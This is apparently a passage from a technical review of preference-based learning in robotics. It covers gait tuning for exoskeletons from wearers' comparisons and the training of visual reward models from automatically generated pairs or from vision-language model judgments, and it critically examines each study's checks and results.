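Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, began with step length alone. Their program uses a Gaussian process instead of fitting weights to features. It gives every gait a value, on the assumption that similar gaits have similar values. After each answer, the program draws one random set of values that is plausible given the answers so far, and the exoskeleton walks with the gait that has the highest value in that set. The person compares this gait with the previous one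 and can suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. The program treats the suggestion as a preference for the changed gait.

Updating the value of every gait becomes too slow when gaits have many settings. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which used six settings, therefore considered only gaits on a random line through the best gait so far and those already tried or suggested. Each person walked for about an hour.

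Both programs look for a good gait and learn little about the others. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) instead tried to map a person's preferences over all gaits except those that felt unsafe or very uncomfortable. Their program chose each gait by information gain. People rated every gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could also compare it with the previous one. A rating on this four-point scale can carry up to two bits of information, twice the maximum for a comparison.

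Other groups have tuned lighter devices that add force at the hip. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) uses a weighted sum of six features that describe when and how strongly the device pushes. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tunes six settings, using a Gaussian process.

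| Study | Settings | People | Questions per person | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, 2019 | 1 | 3 | Up to 19 comparisons, plus suggestions | Blind ranking of three gaits | All three people's rankings matched |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | 6 | 6 | Up to 29 comparisons, plus suggestions | Best gait against four random ones | Best gait won 20 of 24 |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | 4 | 3 | 30 ratings, up to 29 comparisons | Ratings of ten new gaits | Most predictions within one category |
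| Ramella and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 8 | 12 comparisons | Preferred setting against altered versions | Failed for four people when rise times changed |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 6 | | 20 comparisons | Validation of the preferred settings | 90.7% accuracy |

Several of these checks are easy to pass. In the 2019 study, the three gaits had the highest, middle and lowest predicted values, so they probably felt quite different, though a random guess would rank them correctly only one time in six. In the 2020 study, the best gait won all four comparisons for four people, three for a fifth and only one for the sixth. A gait that is better than 80% of the alternatives would win all four comparisons against random gaits 41% of the time, so winning them doesn't show that a gait is the best available.

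The check by Li and colleagues is also lenient, because a program that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of every answer except "very bad". Their 30 training trials covered less than 2% of the 1,750 possible gaits, so the predicted values for the rest depend heavily on the assumption that similar gaits feel similar.

The 12 answers in the study by Ramella and colleagues can't determine six weights precisely. Even if every answer were correct and halved the set of possible weights, the remaining directions for the weight vector would span about 31 degrees. A weighted sum also can't represent a preference for a medium push over both a weak and a strong one. Four people didn't consistently prefer their own setting when the researchers changed how quickly the force built up. The researchers think people notice the rate of buildup less once the timing and strength of the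 peak are right.

Liu and colleagues also measured energy use, on a treadmill and outdoors. People used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy with the preferred settings than in unassisted walking. That reduction reflects both having assistance and tuning it, so it doesn't show how much the 20 comparisons contributed.

Preferences differed between participants in all the Atalante studies. The participants were able-bodied, although the device is meant for people with paralysis. Tucker and colleagues expect users with paraplegia to prefer different gaits, and think preferences may change as people get used to the device.

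## Visual reward models trained without human labellers

The exoskeleton wearers had to answer the questions themselves because nobody else could feel the gait. When a camera can show how an attempt went, software can produce the comparisons instead. Some programs build each pair in a way that determines which item is better. Others use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, to pick the better of two images. With either method, a new task may need no human comparisons, although people still do other work.

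### Making pairs out of recordings

Robometer, the reward model that gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, is the largest example of the first approach. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, started with a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters and trained it on just over a million recordings. Most show one of 21 types of robot, and some show people. Each recording comes with a written instruction, and the program makes pairs in three ways:

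1. **Success against failure.** It takes two attempts at the same instruction and prefers the successful one, or the one with the higher score if the recordings have scores.
2. **Right against wrong task.** It takes recordings of two different tasks, keeps one of the instructions, and prefers the recording that belongs to it.
3. **Forward against rewound.** It plays part of a successful recording backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and prefers the forward version.

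These pairs don't cover every kind of mistake. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* notes that a real setback, such as a dropped object, unfolds forwards in time and so looks different from a rewound video. Wrong-task pairs teach the network to tell one task from another, but they don't cover attempts that get only one detail wrong, such as putting the right cup in the wrong place. Recordings of real failures are the most likely source of such near misses.

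People also did some of the labelling indirectly. Operators steered the robots in many of the recordings, and human evaluators had scored 12,379 recordings, about 1% of the total. Liang and colleagues looked at ten recordings from each source to mark when the task was really finished, which took about two minutes per source. In one collection, a vision-language model had supplied the success labels, and a second model checked them and rejected 45% of the recordings.

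Every clip has eight frames, however long the recording is. Otherwise the network might learn to judge quality by length, for example if failed attempts tend to run until a time limit.

### Two losses and one reward

For the preference loss, the network reads both clips together and outputs the probability that the first is better, whereas the Bradley–Terry model computes this probability from the difference between the two clips' returns. The loss is the usual cross-entropy.

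The progress loss applies to single frames. Eight evenly spaced frames from a successful demonstration have targets of 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. The network predicts a probability distribution over ten levels of progress, and the loss is the cross-entropy between this distribution and the target. In a clip of the wrong task every target is 0, and in a rewound clip the targets fall as the robot appears to undo its work. Most failed attempts have no progress target, because nobody has labelled how far they got. A third loss trains the network to recognise when the task is complete.

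When the robot is learning, the network takes one video as input and its predicted progress is the reward, so the preference output isn't used. Comparisons can therefore affect the reward only by changing the layers that the two outputs share, and the losses don't force the outputs to agree. The theorems about which rewards fit a set of comparisons don't apply, because they assume that the reward itself explains the answers.

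Liang and colleagues also tried a Bradley–Terry loss, which scores each clip separately. This gave a ranking correlation of 0.33 on unfamiliar scenes, compared with 0.64 when the network processed both clips together. They think the network performs better when it can compare the two clips directly.

### What the comparisons add

To measure the effect of comparisons, Liang and colleagues trained three versions and tested them on recordings from scenes absent from the training data.

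| Training | Correlation with time within successful videos | Ranking correlation between attempts | Final reward, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column of results shows whether the reward rises steadily during a successful attempt. A reward that simply increased with time, regardless of the images, would score 1. The ranking correlation is the share of pairs of attempts that the final reward orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. If there were no ties, the three versions would order about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly.

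Progress labels thus trained the network on how a successful attempt unfolds, but did little to prevent it from assigning almost the same final reward to a failed attempt. The comparisons constrained that reward further. They helped even without recordings of failures, when only wrong-task and rewound pairs were available.

The first column is steady, but it doesn't show that the version with only progress labels does poorly on a two-armed Trossen robot. Its correlation there is 0.20, compared with 0.90 for the version with comparisons. This lowers the progress-only version's average to 0.81 when each of the six test collections counts equally.

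The preference output picked the better of two attempts of different quality 82.5% of the time. The progress output's ranking correlation implies about the same accuracy, which suggests that most of what the network learned from comparisons carried over to the reward.

The ranking correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without the rewound-video pairs, to 0.56 without the wrong-task pairs and to 0.59 without the failed-attempt pairs. Rewound and wrong-task clips also have progress targets, so the first two drops don't measure the value of comparisons alone.

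A reward model can rank finished attempts well and still give poor rewards at individual steps. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tested 27 reward models and other evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ones ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them. But the step-by-step scores matched how an attempt usually progresses more closely than they matched the actual state of the task, and no evaluator indicated when the camera view showed too little to judge.

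### Robometer on a robot arm

In the main physical test, a Franka arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. It started with π0, a general-purpose policy that succeeded 20% of the time, and learned by trial and error to steer that policy. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts (85%) with Robometer and 11 of 20 (55%) with RoboReward, which grades attempts from 1 to 5. That difference could still be due to chance. The difference was clearer in a second task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on, where the arm succeeded 70% of the time with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward.

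The reward models also determined when the bowl task counted as complete. RoboReward was right 6 times and wrong 45 times, often giving the highest score when the arm moved some other object. Robometer was right 18 times and never wrong, but it used its task-completion output, which has its own loss, so the test doesn't isolate the value of comparisons. A simulated test on two tasks comes closer, and there policies learned faster from the full reward than from versions without comparisons or without failed attempts.

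The robot's reward also had a hand-written part. Liang and colleagues subtracted 1 from the predicted progress at every step before success, so that the robot couldn't earn more by staying close to completion than by finishing. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine this constant.

### Asking a vision-language model

In the second approach, the vision-language model replaces the human rater during training. It receives the task description and two images from the robot's experience, and a program fits a Bradley–Terry reward to its answers. The model often gives no preference, and these abstentions take as much computing time as answers.

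*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether the vision-language model will answer, then multiplies that probability by the information gain. A pair worth 0.2 bits with a 90% chance of an answer scores 0.18, so the program asks about it before a pair worth 0.5 bits with a 20% chance, which scores 0.1. To get the robot moving usefully at first, SPEAR has the vision-language model write code for a rough reward based on distances between objects. Once the robot stops improving on this reward, the program switches to the one learned from comparisons.

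On six simulated Meta-World tasks, SPEAR succeeded in 88.9% of attempts. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that asks about random pairs, reached 65.1%, and a reward written entirely as code reached 63.4%.

A separate test on opening a drawer, without the rough reward, shows what the choice of questions contributed:

| | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Questions needed to reach 30% success | 1,640 | 960 |
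| Abstentions | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| Usable answers | 729 | 676 |
| Total time | 13.6 hours | 9.1 hours |

The two methods needed almost the same number of usable answers. SPEAR saved time mainly by avoiding questions that would get no answer from the model. Each question took about 30 seconds, and the questions together took up nearly all of the total time. A person taking three to five seconds per question could have answered 960 of them in 48 to 80 minutes.

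The models were right on an average of 92.3% of the pairs they answered. Both frames in each pair came from the same demonstration, and the later frame counted as better. For frames up to five steps apart, the models abstained on 76% of pairs and got 62% of the rest right. For frames more than 30 steps apart, they abstained on 28% and got almost all of the rest right.

Recognising which of two frames came later is easier than judging two separate attempts. When Liang and colleagues used RL-VLM-F's prompt to compare the final images of attempts of different quality, GPT-5 mini ranked them correctly only 55.5% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with SPEAR's 92.3%, because the models and prompts differed and abstentions probably counted as errors. But 92.3% is probably too optimistic for comparisons between attempts.

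Wu and colleagues also ran SPEAR on a physical Mobile ALOHA arm, which learned to open a drawer from 720 comparisons, open a window from 660 and push a ball from 500. They report that the policies converged but give no success rates. The drawer task took 18,200 steps of about a second each, roughly five hours in total, and someone had to reset the drawer after each of 364 attempts. Labelling the 720 comparisons would have taken a person at most an hour, so automating it removed only part of the human work.

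### Ranking several images at once

A vision-language model can also rank several images in one call. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images and fitted the reward with the Plackett–Luce model. This extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}+e^{\hat R(C)}}\cdot\frac{e^{\hat R(B)}}{e^{\hat R(B)}+e^{\hat R(C)}}$$

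If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the chance of this ranking is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. The alternative is to split the ranking into pairs and use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows average success over five runs on three Meta-World tasks.

| Feedback | Calls to the model | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of four, fitted whole | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
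| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 728 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of five, fitted whole | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of five, split into pairs | 728 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Single pairs | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |

Fitting rankings whole and splitting them differed most on the button, at 26% against 7%, but even this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. A ranking of five implies ten pairs, so 728 rankings imply 7,280 comparisons, yet they did not reliably beat 728 single pairs. Results varied so much between runs that a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed.

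Cutting the budget to 182 rankings of three images lowered success on the drawer to 49%, with individual runs anywhere from 0% to 85%.

Katkuri and colleagues made the task easier to see by choosing a closer camera view and making the robot transparent. Even so, the vision-language models they tried struggled with grasping. The paper doesn't report how often the rankings were correct, so it is unclear whether poor labels or poor learning explains the low scores on the door and the button.

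### Separate questions about walking

Still images reveal little about how smoothly a robot walks. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, therefore give a language model logged measurements instead. For each pair of trajectories from a simulated four-legged robot, GPT-5 mini answers separate questions about how well the robot follows the commanded velocity, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. They repeat each question and take the majority answer.

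Chen and colleagues compared the model's answers on 100 pairs with a reward formula written by an expert. When the model was asked for one overall judgment, its answers matched the formula on 63% of pairs. With a separate question for each criterion, they matched the relevant part of the formula on 88% of pairs for velocity, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. Combining the three questions in one prompt reduced the match to 67% for both velocity and stability.

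A network with one output per criterion learns from these answers, and a weighted sum of its outputs gives each state a score $\sigma(s)$. Chen and colleagues chose the weights by hand, with more weight on smoothness for stairs and obstacles. The robot's reward is the change in score from one step to the next:

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

Rewarding changes in the score cancels any constant added to every score, which avoids the problem that Robometer's users solve by subtracting 1. If the robot never stops walking, this favours the same policy as rewarding the score itself. In practice, the robots learned faster and ended up walking better when rewarded for changes in the score.

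Policies trained on reward models, each learned from 500 labelled pairs, tracked the commanded velocity as well as or better than policies trained on the expert's formula, on flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles. The formula also penalises motor torque and joint acceleration, so better velocity tracking doesn't mean better walking in every respect. All the tests were in simulation.

### Whose preference, and about what

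These rewards don't directly express the preferences of the person who will use the robot. Robometer's pairs reflect operators' and evaluators' judgment of what counts as success. In MAPL, the preferences come largely from the prompt, which states that even small changes in the robot's body height should count heavily. SPEAR depends on how the vision-language model interprets a short task description.

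Automatic pairs also contain little information about how a robot should do a task. Suppose two attempts both set the table correctly, but in one the arm swings a knife towards somebody. Robometer's program makes a success-against-failure pair from two successes only if an evaluator has given them different scores, so a reward that penalises the swing and one that ignores it could fit the labels equally well. Eight frames from a 30-second attempt are about four seconds apart, so a brief knock against a glass can fall between them. Because slow and fast attempts both become eight frames, the comparisons can't teach the network to prefer speed.

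Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three other visual reward models against human evaluators' rankings of real robot attempts. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. They tended to reward visible progress even when execution was poor. In one video, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid. All three models still gave high rewards.

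Robometer was not among the three, and it has the advantage of having been trained on many failed attempts. However, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect contact forces or how secure a grasp is, and that they didn't train it to recognise unsafe states.

Tian and colleagues tried to improve one of the models, a prompted GPT-5, by showing it examples of bad behaviour. Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped. Adding videos of failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks but not on tool use. Accuracy on pouring and tool use rose by about 10% only when the examples also included a reward for each moment. The researchers obtained those rewards by having the model score pairs of attempts several times and keeping the scores that agreed with people's preferences, so this improvement again depended on human comparisons.
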